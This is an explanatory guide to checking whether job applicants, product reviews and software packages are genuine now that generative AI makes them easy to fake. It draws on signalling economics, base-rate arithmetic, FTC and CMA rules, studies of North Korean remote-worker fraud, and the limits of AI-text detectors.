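# How to check whether a job applicant, a product review or a software package is genuine when AI can fabricate all three

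## What "genuine" means for an applicant, a review and a package

Employers, shoppers and programmers all judge strangers by material the strangers supply: a résumé and an interview, a product review, or a package, which is reusable code that other programs install. Faking that material convincingly used to take time and skill, which deterred many would-be fakers. Generative AI, which produces text, images, video, sound and computer code on request, has made it easy.

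Anyone checking whether something is genuine first has to decide what the word means, because it covers three questions: who is behind it, whether its claims are true, and whether it will do what it promises. Something often passes on one question and fails on another, so a check that settles one can leave the others open.

### Three questions in one word

For a job applicant, the question of who is behind the application is whether the person on the video call is the person whose name and documents the employer has. The claims are the applicant's degrees, past jobs and dates. The promise is that this same person will do the work, about as well as the application suggests. An applicant can use their real name but invent a degree. Another can have a real name and a real degree, pass the interview, and then hand the job to someone else. An impostor can use the identity of a working engineer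 and submit a résumé that accurately describes the engineer but not the person on the call.

An honest applicant may still perform poorly in the job. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence described hiring as an investment under uncertainty, because an employer cannot observe a person's productivity beforehand and may not learn it until well after the hire. No check before the first day can fully predict how someone will perform.

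Regulators have had to define what makes a review genuine because they penalise businesses for fake ones. The *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024), issued by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), bars businesses from creating or selling reviews that misrepresent whether the reviewer exists, whether they used the product, or what happened when they did. In one of the agency's examples, a business employs a real consumer to write fifty reviews under the names of different customers, none of whom exist. The ban does not extend to insincere opinions. According to FTC staff, it does not cover a reviewer who claims to like a product but privately doesn't.

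*Fake reviews* (2025), from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), defines a fake review as one that purports to reflect a person's genuine experience and does not. The reviewer need not have paid for anything, so someone who received the product as a gift can write a genuine review. So can a guest who left a hotel early because they felt unsafe.

A review also implies that the writer has no hidden stake in the sale. An undisclosed payment makes that implication false even if every word of the review is true. The CMA therefore treats "concealed incentivised reviews" as a separate category. It counts discounts, free products and invitations to events as payment, but usually not a place in a prize draw. The British consumer organisation Which? makes a similar distinction, calling such reviews misleading and using "fake" only when the reviewer has no first-hand experience. The FTC's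 rule bans businesses from paying for five-star reviews even if the reviewers disclose the payment, because the payment then depends on the rating.

A developer who installs a package wants the one published by the project they had in mind, not a stranger's package with a nearly identical name. The implicit claim is that the package contains the project's public source code, unaltered. The promise is that it will do its job without doing harm, such as copying passwords off the machine. An attacker who steals a maintainer's login can publish an altered version under the right name. A maintainer who turns hostile can publish harmful code openly, under the right name and in a package that matches its source. A package can also be genuine and still dangerous, because an honest volunteer can leave a security hole by mistake.

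| | Who is behind it? | Are the claims true? | Will it do what it promises? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Applicant** | The person matches the name and documents | The degrees, jobs and dates are real | The person hired does the work, and can do it |
| **Review** | A real customer wrote it | The experience happened as described | No hidden payment lies behind the opinion |
| **Package** | It is the intended project, from its own maintainers | The code is the project's code, unaltered | It does no harm when it runs |

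### Why AI-made does not mean fake

AI does not appear in any of the nine boxes. Many honest people use it to write applications, reviews and code. In April 2023, Freelancer.com, a large online marketplace for short remote jobs, launched a tool that writes a cover letter from the job post in one click. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that 64.6% of the workers with access used it at least once. The tool came with their membership, and using it did not make them impostors. Among reviewers, McGraw Hill's *Fake Online Reviews Become More Common with AI* (2025) mentions non-native English speakers who use AI to make sure they have the right words. Programmers now use AI to generate a good deal of honest code.

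Review sites disagree about how much AI help to allow. ABC News' *The internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?* reported that Amazon and Trustpilot accept AI-assisted reviews of genuine experiences, while Yelp requires reviewers to write their own. A diner who has a chatbot tidy up a review of a real meal therefore breaks Yelp's guidelines, but the review is still genuine by the CMA's definition.

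People still fake reviews by hand, without any software. The CMA's examples of illegal commissioning include a trader who asks people to buy an item and reimburses them after a positive review, and another who offers an unhappy customer a gift card to remove the criticism.

In 2024 the FTC barred Rytr, a company that sells an AI writing assistant, from offering any service for generating reviews. The FTC's complaint noted that some users had generated hundreds or even thousands of them. In December 2025 the agency reversed itself. It reasoned in its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* that the tool has legitimate uses, such as producing an editable first draft, and that the complaint never alleged that anyone had published the reviews. The order also relies on the White House's plan to remove burdens on AI, so it is partly a statement of policy. The FTC still acts against fake reviews,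 though. The law firm Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr* points out that about thirty minutes later the agency announced warning letters to ten companies under the review rule.

Still, the original complaint had a point in objecting to a service that turned very little input into detailed reviews without regard for accuracy. A customer might type "good blender" and post the three paragraphs that come back, with remarks on the motor and how well it crushes ice. The customer and the purchase are real, but the remarks describe things that nobody experienced. AI help becomes falsehood when it adds facts, as it also does when it polishes a résumé and adds an extra skill.

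### Why effort used to count as evidence

If honest and dishonest people use the same tools, why did anyone ever learn much from a well-made application? Spence's 1973 paper gives the standard answer. People who return to a market repeatedly have a reason to be truthful because they have a reputation to protect, but job seekers enter the market too rarely for that. Spence argued that cost, which includes time and strain as well as money, can take the place of reputation. He used the word "signal" for any observable trait that an applicant can change, with education as his main example, and showed that a signal separates good applicants from poor ones only if it costs the good ones less. If it costs everyone the same, everyone makes the same choice about it and the employer learns nothing.

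His example has two groups of workers. A member of the weaker group is worth 1 to the employer and a member of the stronger group is worth 2. Reaching education level *y* costs a weaker worker *y* and a stronger one *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone at or above some bar and 1 to anyone below it. Put the bar at 1.5:

- A weaker worker who reaches it ends up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. Staying at zero education pays 1, so the weaker worker stays there.
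- A stronger worker who reaches it ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25. That beats 1, so the stronger worker makes the effort.

The employer's guess about which group each applicant belongs to proves correct, and it would with any education threshold between 1 and 2. Education in this example teaches people nothing and sorts them only because it is harder for the weaker group to get.

Suppose the signal is a written application, and AI cuts its cost to a tenth for both groups. A weaker worker who meets the old bar now nets 2 − 0.15 = 1.85, so everyone applies. The employer can fix this by raising the bar to 15, where the costs are again 1.5 for weaker workers and 0.75 for stronger ones, and only the stronger ones apply. Raising the bar no longer works if AI also closes the gap between the groups, so that meeting a bar of *y* costs both *y*/10. Weaker workers then stay out only if the bar is above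 10, and stronger workers apply only if it is below 10, so no bar can separate them.

Without a working signal, the employer can't tell strong applicants from weak ones and has to pay everyone the average. Whether this hurts the strong applicants depends on how many of the others are weak. If nine applicants in ten are weak, the average is 1.1, which is less than the 1.25 the strong ones netted before. If half are weak, the average is 1.5, and the strong ones gain because they no longer spend anything on proving themselves. Spence noted that signalling can leave even the stronger group worse off.

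*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) models the case in which AI narrows the gap between weaker and stronger applicants without closing it. It assumes that AI saves everyone effort but saves weaker applicants more. A slightly better letter then no longer shows that an applicant is stronger, since a weaker applicant with AI may write it with less effort than a stronger one without. The stronger applicant has to write a far better letter or turn to evidence that AI cannot easily supply, such as a supervised work trial. Employers can still learn who is able, but proving ability may take more effort than it did before AI, and employers can offer only limited trial time. The model is theoretical and assumes two ability levels and no outright fraud, but evidence from Freelancer.com is consistent with it. Cui and colleagues found that the link between a well-tailored letter and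 a callback fell by about half after the AI tool arrived, and *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) estimated that the ablest workers lose jobs once letters no longer signal ability.

Spence thought his argument applied well beyond hiring, and it fits reviews and packages fairly well. A customer could describe a week with a vacuum cleaner from memory in five minutes, while an impostor had to make it up. Someone who wrote a program could document it more easily than someone who had copied it. Because faking took more effort in both cases, a detailed review or a well-documented package was some evidence that it was genuine.

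### Content cues and external records

The remaining things to check are content cues and external records. A content cue is a feature of the text, image, video or code itself that people take as a sign that it is genuine, such as specific detail in a review, a face that moves naturally on a call, or careful documentation in a package. An external record is kept by someone other than the party being checked, such as a university's list of graduates, a former employer's payroll or a shop's sales system. Whoever makes a fake controls every content cue in it, but to get a false entry into an external record they have to break into it, win over its keeper, or make the recorded event happen.

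That last route is easier than it sounds. When a trader reimburses a shopper for a positive review, the shopper has made a real purchase, and the sales system logs it correctly. But a record is evidence only of what its keeper observed, and a record of payment can't show whether the buyer ever opened the box. The keeper's independence also matters. A shop's sales data are an external record for checking whether a reviewer bought the product, but not for checking whether the shop is buying reviews, because the shop is then the suspect and keeps the data itself.

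Relying on external records also disadvantages genuine people who don't have any yet. Employers on Freelancer.com began to rely less on cover letters and more on work histories, and Cui and colleagues warn that this may favour established workers over newcomers.

### How strangers get in

Most employers advertise a job, use software and recruiters to narrow the pool, interview a few people and make an offer. Many contact past employers or run a background check only around the time of the offer, so early sorting relies mostly on content cues. Freelancer.com reverses part of that order. Workers bid on a posted job with a price and a letter, and in Cui and colleagues' data the average job drew about 51 bids. The platform ranks the bids by a reputation score that it computes from past reviews, so the employer sees a worker's record before reading the letter. Free members could send six bids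 a month, and subscribers to the $8.95 plan could send a hundred.

Review sites may be open or closed. Trustpilot (2024), in a submission to the Australian government, described itself as "open to everybody". Its *Who can write a review and when?*, as archived in 2022, counts a phone call or a cancelled order as enough experience to write a review, and advises reviewers to keep a receipt or a screenshot in case they need one. The CMA describes a closed site as one that takes a feed of sales from a business's order system and invites only those customers to write reviews. British law requires sites that publish reviews to take reasonable steps to keep fakes out, but in the US the FTC's rule does not require sites that merely host reviews to investigate them.

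Package registries, the public sites that distribute packages, are the most open of all. Examples are npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Anyone can open an account without proving their legal identity, and the first person to publish under an unused name generally keeps it. No editor reads the code before it goes live, though automated scans and user complaints catch some harmful packages afterwards. To install a package, a developer types one line with its name. The installer also fetches every package it depends on, so the code can come from dozens of authors the developer has never heard of.

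## How common fakes are, and how far a flag can be trusted

A check that is right about nearly everyone it flags in one pool of applicants can be wrong about nearly everyone it flags in another, even if it works equally well in both, because the base rate differs. The base rate is the share of fakes among everything checked, and anyone acting on a flag needs at least a rough idea of it. Several published figures seem to provide one, but they range from a fraction of a percent to nearly half, partly because they count different things. Most come from companies that sell protection against fakes.

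### What the published figures count

Much of the evidence on fake applicants concerns a single scheme. North Korea directs skilled IT workers, many of them living in countries such as China and Russia, to take remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities and hand their earnings to the state. Endorsed, a San Francisco startup, sells software that screens applications for signs of fraud, including this scheme. Gerut (2026), in *Half of remote IT job applications now carry North Korean fraud patterns*, reported that the software found patterns associated with the scheme in 11% of applications for remote IT jobs in the US in the third quarter of 2024 and 44% a year later. Endorsed estimates 47% for the most recent quarter.

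Endorsed's software flags applications for people to review, so these percentages show how many looked suspicious, not how many turned out to be fake. Trustpilot's 11% removal rate for reviews is also a count of flags. The percentages are also shares of applications, which can be very different from shares of applicants. Nisos' *People, Process, Personas* describes a North Korean cell whose 22 operatives sent more than 170,000 applications between December 2024 and September 2025, over 7,700 each, and received 76 job offers. It would take 1,700 honest job seekers sending 100 applications each to match that volume. A recruiter reading applications needs to know the share of applications, but that figure would badly overstate how many job seekers are impostors.

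Pindrop, which sells software for detecting deepfakes (video, images or sound in which AI has replaced or invented a person's face or voice), studied its own hiring. *Why Your Hiring Process is Now a Cybersecurity Vulnerability* (Shahbuddin, 2025) reports that a job Pindrop posted in April 2025 drew 541 applications in five days. Reviewers flagged 101 of them for signs such as past employers that looked like shell companies. Pindrop also moved unflagged applicants forward, and found that three of these 440 had internet addresses linked to North Korean operations.

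Pindrop suspected that 1 in 343 applicants across its openings had links to North Korea. The April job and an earlier one with more than 800 applicants drew roughly 1,350 people in total. If those two jobs supplied the sample, the ratio rests on about four applicants, and one more would have made it 1 in 270. Pindrop only suspected these links, but by July Fortune (2025) was quoting its chief executive as saying that one applicant in 343 "is from North Korea". The company's figure for 2026 is 1 in 47. Halbert (2026), in *Why DPRK IT Workers Change Everything*, cautions that this describes Pindrop's own applicants and not the whole industry. In 2025, 1 in 6 of Pindrop's applicants showed some sign of fraud, North Korean or not.

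GetReal Security, another seller of deepfake defences, counted firms instead of applicants. In its survey, 41% of IT, security, risk and fraud leaders said their company had hired and onboarded a fraudulent candidate (Sutherland, 2026, *41% of Organizations Have Hired a Fake Candidate*). BriefGlance's *The Ghost in the Machine* (2025) puts the sample at over 600 leaders, and Biometric Update's *Deepfake penetration outpacing security preparedness* gives the 41% as a share of organisations with at least 1,000 employees. Firms that size hire so many people that a tiny rate of fakes can affect a large share of firms. If one new hire in a thousand were an impostor, a company that hired 500 people would have a 39% chance of hiring at least one.

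The advisory firm Gartner (2025) predicts that one in four candidate profiles worldwide will be fake by 2028, but it did not explain its method when it announced the forecast. In October 2025, Gartner (2025) described such profiles as containing "material identity misrepresentation", which excludes honest applicants who only used AI to write a letter. Gartner also surveyed 3,000 candidates, and 6% admitted that they had posed as someone else in an interview or had someone pose as them. The true share may well be higher, since people have reason to hide fraud and professional impostors are unlikely to fill in the questionnaire.

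Some hiring staff define fraud far more loosely. Biometric Update's *Deepfake candidates, AI resumes increasingly infiltrate hiring processes* reports that half of the hiring professionals in a Software Finder survey regarded an "AI-enhanced" résumé as a form of fraud. Gartner found that 39% of candidates had used AI while applying, so that definition would count many honest applicants as frauds. Personal impressions vary even more. One startup founder told Fortune (2025) that about 95% of the résumés he receives come from North Korean engineers pretending to be American.

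Amazon has flagged nearly 3,900 attempts by suspected North Korean operatives to get jobs there (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Amazon flags nearly 3,900 attempts by suspected North Korean operatives*). The tally roughly doubled in a year, though better detection could account for some of the rise. Calculating a base rate would also require the number of applications Amazon received.

The best-known figures for packages are also bare counts. Sonatype, which sells a firewall against harmful packages, identified more than 454,600 new malicious ones in 2025. Many of them pose little danger to people who install them. Sonatype's *Open Source Malware at the Gate* attributes 55.9% to abuse of the registries, such as publishing packages in bulk to collect cryptocurrency rewards or clicks on spam links. It classes another 27.5% as potentially unwanted, a group that includes empty packages. One campaign published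 169,538 packages, more than a third of the year's total. About 17,700 packages, or 3.9%, contained code that steals secrets such as access keys.

Bulk campaigns also make the count of malicious packages vary widely. In the first quarter of 2026, Sonatype (2026) observed the equivalent of one malicious package every six minutes, or about 21,600 in all. Its running total was 1.233 million at the end of 2025 and, according to its *Q2 2026 Open Source Malware Index* (2026), 1.8 million at the end of June 2026. If the company kept counting in the same way, more than half a million packages were added between April and June. The danger to developers depends on which packages they install, so it surely did not grow twenty-five-fold in those months. The Shai-Hulud attack of September 2025 added only about 500 packages to the count, but they were harmful new versions of legitimate packages, published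 through hijacked accounts.

### What a flag proves

Two error rates describe a check. Its sensitivity is the share of fakes that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of genuine cases that it wrongly flags. Neither number answers the recruiter's question, which is how likely a flagged applicant is to be fake. That is the positive predictive value, and it depends on the base rate as well:

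positive predictive value = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ [(base rate × sensitivity) + ((1 − base rate) × false positive rate)]

Suppose, for illustration, that a check catches 90% of fakes (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 5% of genuine applications (its false positive rate). If 1 in 343 applications is fake, a pool of 10,000 holds about 29 fakes and 9,971 genuine applications. The check flags about 26 of the fakes and 499 of the genuine applications, so only 26 of its 525 flags, or about 5%, are right. The table repeats the calculation for other published rates, treating each as if it were the true share of fakes.

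| Base rate | Fakes in 10,000 | Fakes flagged | Fakes missed | Genuine cases flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 343 | 29 | 26 | 3 | 499 | 5% |
| 1 in 47 | 213 | 191 | 21 | 489 | 28% |
| 11% | 1,100 | 990 | 110 | 445 | 69% |
| 47% | 4,700 | 4,230 | 470 | 265 | 94% |

The more common fakes are, the more a flag can be trusted and the less a clean result can. If 47% of applications are fake, about one in twelve of those that pass the check is fake. If 1 in 343 is fake, the share among those that pass is about three in 10,000.

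The 11% and 47% are the shares of applications that were flagged, including false alarms, and correcting for those alarms matters more for the lower figure. A check with a 5% false positive rate would flag 5% of applications even if every applicant were honest. If it flags 11%, about 7% of applications are fake, and 58% of the flags are right, instead of the 69% expected if 11% were fake. With a 10% false positive rate, only about 1% would be fake. The correction changes the 47% much less. Under either assumption, between 46% and 49% of those applications are fake, so false alarms could explain that figure only if the software wrongly flagged a far larger share of honest applicants.

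An employer rarely knows the error rates of its own checks. To estimate sensitivity, it has to look for fakes among the people it cleared, as Pindrop did with its 440 unflagged applicants. To estimate the false positive rate, it has to run the check on people it knows to be genuine. Without that comparison, it can't tell whether a pattern found among fakes is useful. Shahbuddin and Halbert (2026), in *Extending GitLab’s Findings*, found that 29.6% of Pindrop's confirmed fraudulent applicants used a VPN, a service that hides where an internet connection comes from. They had not yet compared this with genuine applicants, many of whom also use VPNs. If 30% of genuine applicants use one, VPN use doesn't help an employer identify fakes. Pindrop does not treat VPN use alone as grounds for more suspicion.

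Error rates also go out of date. Recruiters learned to distrust new LinkedIn profiles, and Halbert notes that impostors increasingly switched to repurposed older accounts.

### When a second check helps

If 1 in 343 applicants is fake, there are 342 genuine applicants for every fake. The example check flags 90% of fakes and 5% of genuine applicants, so a fake is 18 times as likely to be flagged as a genuine applicant. Among flagged applicants, there are therefore 19 genuine people for every fake (342 ÷ 18).

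If the flagged applicants then go through a different check that is equally good and independent of the first, failing it multiplies the odds that an applicant is fake by another 18, to 18 fakes for every 19 genuine people. About 49% of the applicants who fail both checks are fake, up from 5% after one. But more fakes get through, because each check misses a tenth of them and the two together catch only 81%.

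Two checks are "independent" here if genuine applicants who fail one are no more likely than other genuine applicants to fail the other, and the same is true of fakes. Two screening tools that both count a short online history against an applicant are not independent, because a new graduate may fail both. Suppose the second tool flags half of the genuine people whom the first wrongly flagged, instead of 5% of them. Both tools then flag about 24 fakes and 249 genuine applicants, so only 9% of the double flags are right. If both tools apply the same rule to the same profile, the share of flags that are right stays at the single tool's 5%.

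Checks that share a source can also make an impostor look well confirmed. One of the suspected North Korean applicants at Pindrop called himself Shamar. Reviewers had not flagged his résumé, and his LinkedIn profile had a verification badge and had passed an identity check by the company CLEAR with a Jamaican government ID. If LinkedIn gave him the badge because he passed the ID check, anyone who can get a false document past CLEAR gets both, and a recruiter might mistake them for two separate reassurances. The evidence against him came from other sources: software on the video call detected a swapped face, and his internet address belonged to a VPN service that security researchers have repeatedly linked to North Korean workers.

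Before paying for another check, an employer should find out where the check's information comes from. A university and a former employer keep separate records, but two background-check companies that buy the same database will both repeat its mistakes.

### Why fakes look like ordinary applicants

Endorsed also looked for common traits in a sample of 175,000 applications, for all types of jobs, that it had flagged as suspicious in 2026. The applicants most often claimed to live in Texas (26.5%), followed by California (14.4%) and Florida (7.2%). Common cities included Dallas, Austin and Houston. Applicants most often listed the University of North Texas and the University of Texas at Austin as their schools, and Amazon, Google and Meta as past employers. Common first names were Sai, Michael, David and Kevin. More than half of the applications included a LinkedIn profile.

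A recruiter who treated these traits as warning signs would mostly flag honest applicants. David Head, Endorsed's chief executive, told Gerut that impostors choose familiar details because real applicants have them, and that one or even several of these traits should never be grounds for suspicion.

Rough arithmetic supports him. About one American in eleven lives in Texas. If genuine applicants are spread across the country like everyone else, a Texas address is about three times as common among flagged applications as among genuine ones. Even if every flagged application were fake and fakes made up 11% of all applications, about three in four applicants rejected for living in Texas would be genuine. Rejecting people called Sai, a common name among people of South Indian descent, would also turn away honest applicants because of their ancestry.

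Details that honest applicants have no reason to have in common are better evidence. Shahbuddin and Halbert describe how Pindrop started from one confirmed impostor and used overlaps, such as identical résumés under different names, to find 23 more suspicious applicants going back to 2023. Two honest engineers may both be called David and have studied in Austin, but they are very unlikely to submit the same résumé. Impostors may learn to avoid this mistake as well. CJ Moses, a security executive at Amazon, told DiMolfetta that applicants are using AI to make false work histories harder to spot.

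### Deciding how much to check

Once an employer has a rough probability that an applicant is fake, what to do depends on the cost of missing a fake and the cost of rejecting someone genuine. If those are the only two choices, rejection makes sense when

probability of a fake > cost of a wrongful rejection ÷ (cost of a wrongful rejection + cost of a missed fake)

If a false alarm and a missed fake are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. If a missed fake is ten times as harmful, the threshold falls to about 9%, which is still above the 5% probability of a fake after a single flag at a base rate of 1 in 343.

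Usually there is a third choice, which is to check again. Count a wrongful rejection as 1 and a missed fake as 10, and take the 525 flagged applications from the 1-in-343 example:

- Rejecting all of them costs about 500, nearly all of it borne by genuine applicants.
- Ignoring the flags costs about 260, because 26 fakes get through.
- Running an independent second check, and rejecting only those who fail it too, costs about 50 plus the price of the checks.

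The second check saves the equivalent of about 210 wrongful rejections compared with ignoring the flags, or 0.4 for each applicant it covers. It is worth running if checking an applicant costs less than 0.4 times as much as a wrongful rejection. The overlapping tool described earlier, repeating half of the first tool's false alarms, would bring the total loss to about 275, which is worse than ignoring the flags even if the tool is free.

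The harm done by fraudulent hires is harder to estimate. Halbert writes that some only collect a salary, while others misuse their access or let accomplices in. The harm also depends on how much access the employer gives new staff. Zorz (2026) reports in *Suspected North Korean IT workers reached onboarding at companies with open data* that the security company Material Security found suspected North Korean workers who had reached onboarding at firms where any new account could open sensitive files. A firm that gives new staff access only to what they need loses less when a fake gets through, so it has less reason to reject applicants on thin evidence.

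A wrongful rejection mostly harms the applicant, so employers can easily underestimate the harm. In the Software Finder survey, nearly half of hiring professionals said they reject candidates on suspicion of AI use. The harm is greater if many employers buy the same screening software, because they may all reject an honest applicant whom the software wrongly flags.

The balance is usually very different for packages. If a developer who turns down a genuine package spends an hour finding another, and one who installs a harmful package spends a thousand hours on repairs, the developer should refuse any package with more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful. A shopper who trusts a fake review of a blender risks roughly the price of the blender, and one who skips a genuine review can read the next, so a few minutes of checking is enough. A review site needs stronger evidence than a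 shopper does, because deleting a genuine review silences a customer and keeps the information from every later shopper.

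## Screening an application before the interview

An employer can read an application for cues in its content, such as a letter that fits the job, and check its claims against external records. Reading is quick, and the employer has to do it anyway. Calling universities and former employers takes longer, so it makes sense to save the calls for shortlisted applicants. AI has made the content cues less reliable, and organised impostors have learned to pass some of the record checks.

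### One offer per 2,196 applications

The most detailed account of how impostors fare covers the North Korean cell of 22 operatives mentioned earlier. The security company Nisos traced the cell after a suspected operative applied for a job at the company. Nisos (2026) tracks the cell's applications over about nine months, through to job offers, and counts at least 166,893 of them, a more exact figure than 170,000.

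| Stage | Whole cell | Per operative | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 166,893 | 7,586 | |
| Interviews | 21,645 | 984 | 13%, or 1 in 8 |
| Offers | 76 | 3.5 | 0.35%, or 1 in 285 |

The cell got one offer for every 2,196 applications. An honest job seeker with the same success rate who sent 100 applications would have less than a 5% chance of a single offer. For the cell the rate was good enough, because AI wrote the résumés and a rejection cost almost nothing. Each operative sent about 28 applications a day and ended up with three or four offers, in a market where the jobs paid roughly $55,000 to $230,000. (The company's blog post, Nisos' *Inside a DPRK Employment Fraud Operation*, gives 0.35% as the share of applications that led to an offer. That is the share of interviews; the share of applications was about 0.05%.)

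Seven in eight applications did not lead to an interview, but this does not mean employers suspected the applications were fabricated, since an employer with one vacancy turns down nearly everyone. The share that led to an interview may have been lower than 13%, because some employers interview the same person several times.

Better screening protects the employer who does it, but it may not stop the cell. If every employer let through half as many of the cell's applications, the cell could send twice as many and get the same number of interviews. Flare's *North Korean IT Worker Employment Fraud* (2026), which presents joint research with IBM, describes people in such schemes who sometimes send more than 120 applications a day. Screening still saves interviewers' time. At half an hour each, the cell's interviews took up about 10,800 hours, or 142 hours for every offer.

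Honest applicants also suffer from the volume of applications. Galdin and Silbert found that the average small coding job on Freelancer.com drew 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards. They estimate that the number employers considered rose only from about 12 to 17.

In *We posted a job. Then came the AI slop*, Losowsky (2026) describes advertising for an engineer at the US news organisations The Markup and CalMatters. More than 400 applications arrived within 12 hours, and many looked fake. In less than a day he took the advert off three large job sites and relied on the newsrooms' own outreach. After that, few suspicious applications arrived. Genuine engineers who look for work only on those sites will also have missed the job.

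### What a cover letter is still worth

Galdin and Silbert mainly examine what employers lose when anyone can produce a well-tailored letter. They studied about 61,000 coding jobs posted on Freelancer.com between January 2021 and July 2024, with 2.7 million applications. They used a language model to score letters on nine criteria, such as whether the writer had clearly read the job post and understood the task. Letters that a worker had copied almost unchanged from another application got no credit for tailoring. They measured effort by the time between a worker's first click on the post and the application, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

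In that period, workers who took longer wrote better-tailored letters, even when comparing letters by the same worker. A letter that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances as much as asking for $26 less, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. From late March 2024, the same difference was worth only about $15. Among letters written with the platform's AI tool, those that took less time tended to score higher. A good letter also no longer predicted that the worker, once hired, would complete the job successfully.

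Galdin and Silbert modelled the market using data from before ChatGPT, then simulated hiring without letters. In the simulation, employers hire workers from the ablest fifth 19% less often and those from the least able fifth 14% more often. Abler workers tend to need higher pay, so they lose out when employers give more weight to price. Reputation is a poor substitute for the letter, since it and other visible characteristics explain only about 3% of the differences in ability estimated with the model. Employers have turned to reputation anyway, and Cui and colleagues found that its link with callbacks grew 22% stronger after the AI tool arrived.

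The simulation assumes that letters become worthless, but real ones kept some of their value. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or job completion in the months after the tool's launch. They call this result preliminary, but it is evidence against a large immediate drop in the quality of hires. Both studies concern applicants' ability rather than their identity, which even an excellent letter could not confirm before AI.

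### AI-text detectors and spelling mistakes

Some employers may hope to restore the letter's value with an AI-text detector, which estimates whether AI wrote a text. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 detectors on academic manuscripts written by non-native English speakers between 2018 and 2022. Nearly all of the manuscripts predate ChatGPT, so the researchers counted every flag as a false positive. Six detectors flagged between 88% and 100% of the manuscripts, three flagged between 17% and 25%, and four flagged less than 1%. The last four may still be poor detectors, because one that never flagged anything would score 0%.

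The researchers also tested the same manuscripts after professional editors had polished them. One detector's false positive rate rose from 25% to 32% and another's fell from 17% to 8%, although people had done all the rewriting, so the detectors were evidently responding to style. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that older detectors wrongly flagged more than half of a set of English-test essays by non-native writers, but far fewer once ChatGPT had improved the vocabulary. Using AI could therefore make an honest applicant who writes in a second language less likely to be flagged.

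None of this work tested résumés, which are likely to be harder to judge because many are both short and edited. According to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), detectors do poorly on short passages and on AI sentences that people have edited. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) found that a 2019 detector flagged short Reddit posts more often than long ones. It also flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people, against 1.5% from general forums. That gap is small and the detector is old, but an employer who buys a newer one rarely knows whether it has a similar bias.

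Even a perfect AI detector could show only that an applicant used AI, not that the applicant is an impostor. An employer who needs to know how well someone writes without help learns more from a short supervised writing task.

Language mistakes have become a weaker warning sign because impostors can use AI to avoid them. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Conducting Data Extortion* (2025) advised employers to check résumés for typos and unusual terms. A July 2026 alert from eleven countries said that North Korean workers may use language models to write convincingly in a second language (Japan's Ministry of Finance (2026), *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers*). As impostors make fewer mistakes, a larger share of the applicants recruiters reject for mistakes will be honest people who wrote without help.

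### The résumé against the advert and the calendar

A recruiter can compare a résumé with the job advert in a minute or two, but a close match is only weak evidence of fraud. The résumés from the cell Nisos described mirrored the adverts, as many honest ones do.

A more useful check is whether the work makes sense for the employer named. One of Losowsky's applicants claimed to have worked with journalists on data visualisations while employed by a trucking company. Another claimed to have built The Markup's website, which Losowsky knew was false. The trucking claim is unlikely but could be true, so a recruiter can ask about it before rejecting the applicant.

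Losowsky also received many answers to "Why do you want to work with us?" that followed the same four-sentence pattern. This may only mean that the applicants used the same tool, since honest applicants who give a chatbot the same question and job advert can easily get similar answers.

A screener can compare the dates in an application with outside facts. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so a résumé that describes building a product on ChatGPT in 2021 must contain an error. The same kind of check works for education. TechRadar's *Amazon is reportedly being deluged with North Korean job applicants* says that Amazon's security team often sees degrees from universities that do not offer the course, and CyberInsider also reports academic calendars that do not match.

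A recruiter can check each date, course and skill in an application on public websites in a few minutes. These checks can prove that a claim is false, but not whether the applicant lied, made a typing error or used an AI tool that added a modern skill to an old job. Universities also rename and close courses, so a recruiter who consults only the current prospectus may wrongly doubt an older graduate. A consistent history is only weak evidence that an applicant is genuine, because an impostor who copies a real person's career also copies the correct dates.

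### Contact details and duplicate applications

Records of an email address or phone number can show how long someone has used it under a given name. Most people's contact details go back years. Socure, which sells identity checks, interviewed an applicant who called himself Anthony from Staten Island and claimed to have worked at Meta. Gerut (2025) reports in *‘Anthony from Staten Island’ said he developed a chat tool for Meta* that his email address and phone number had been tied to his name for only weeks.

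A short history may be a sign of an impostor. Operatives in the cell Nisos described used real people's details but usually added new email and LinkedIn accounts that they controlled. A genuine applicant may also have a short history if they have just moved to the country, changed their name or set up a separate address for job hunting. A long history is weak reassurance, because impostors also use older accounts. Amazon's security chief warned that fraudsters have hijacked dormant LinkedIn accounts, according to The Star (2025).

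The format of a phone number is even weaker evidence. Amazon's investigators have noticed that suspicious applicants often write "+1" before a US number where most Americans write "1". CyberInsider reports that the investigators give this little weight unless other signs support it. Anyone used to making international calls might write the number that way.

Employers usually have to pay a data provider to look up the history of an applicant's contact details. Rivka Little, an executive at Socure, recommends doing this in the background so that applicants don't have to send identity documents at the start. Her company would profit from that, but the advice spares honest applicants some effort. However, applicants who don't know about the check can't explain why their phone number is new.

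Comparing applications with one another takes less effort because an employer can search its own records. The FBI recommends looking for the same résumé content or contact details under different names. Losowsky found repeated phone numbers and email addresses, and in one case two completely different résumés with the same name, postal address and phone number. Nisos found a suspected operative's name on a second résumé that listed a different city but the same university and similar employers.

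When two résumés contradict each other, the recruiter first has to establish that they belong to the same person, since many people share a name and relatives may share an address or phone number. Honest people also keep several versions of their résumé and leave out jobs that aren't relevant to a particular post, so an omission is much weaker evidence of fabrication than two different employers listed for the same full-time job in the same months.

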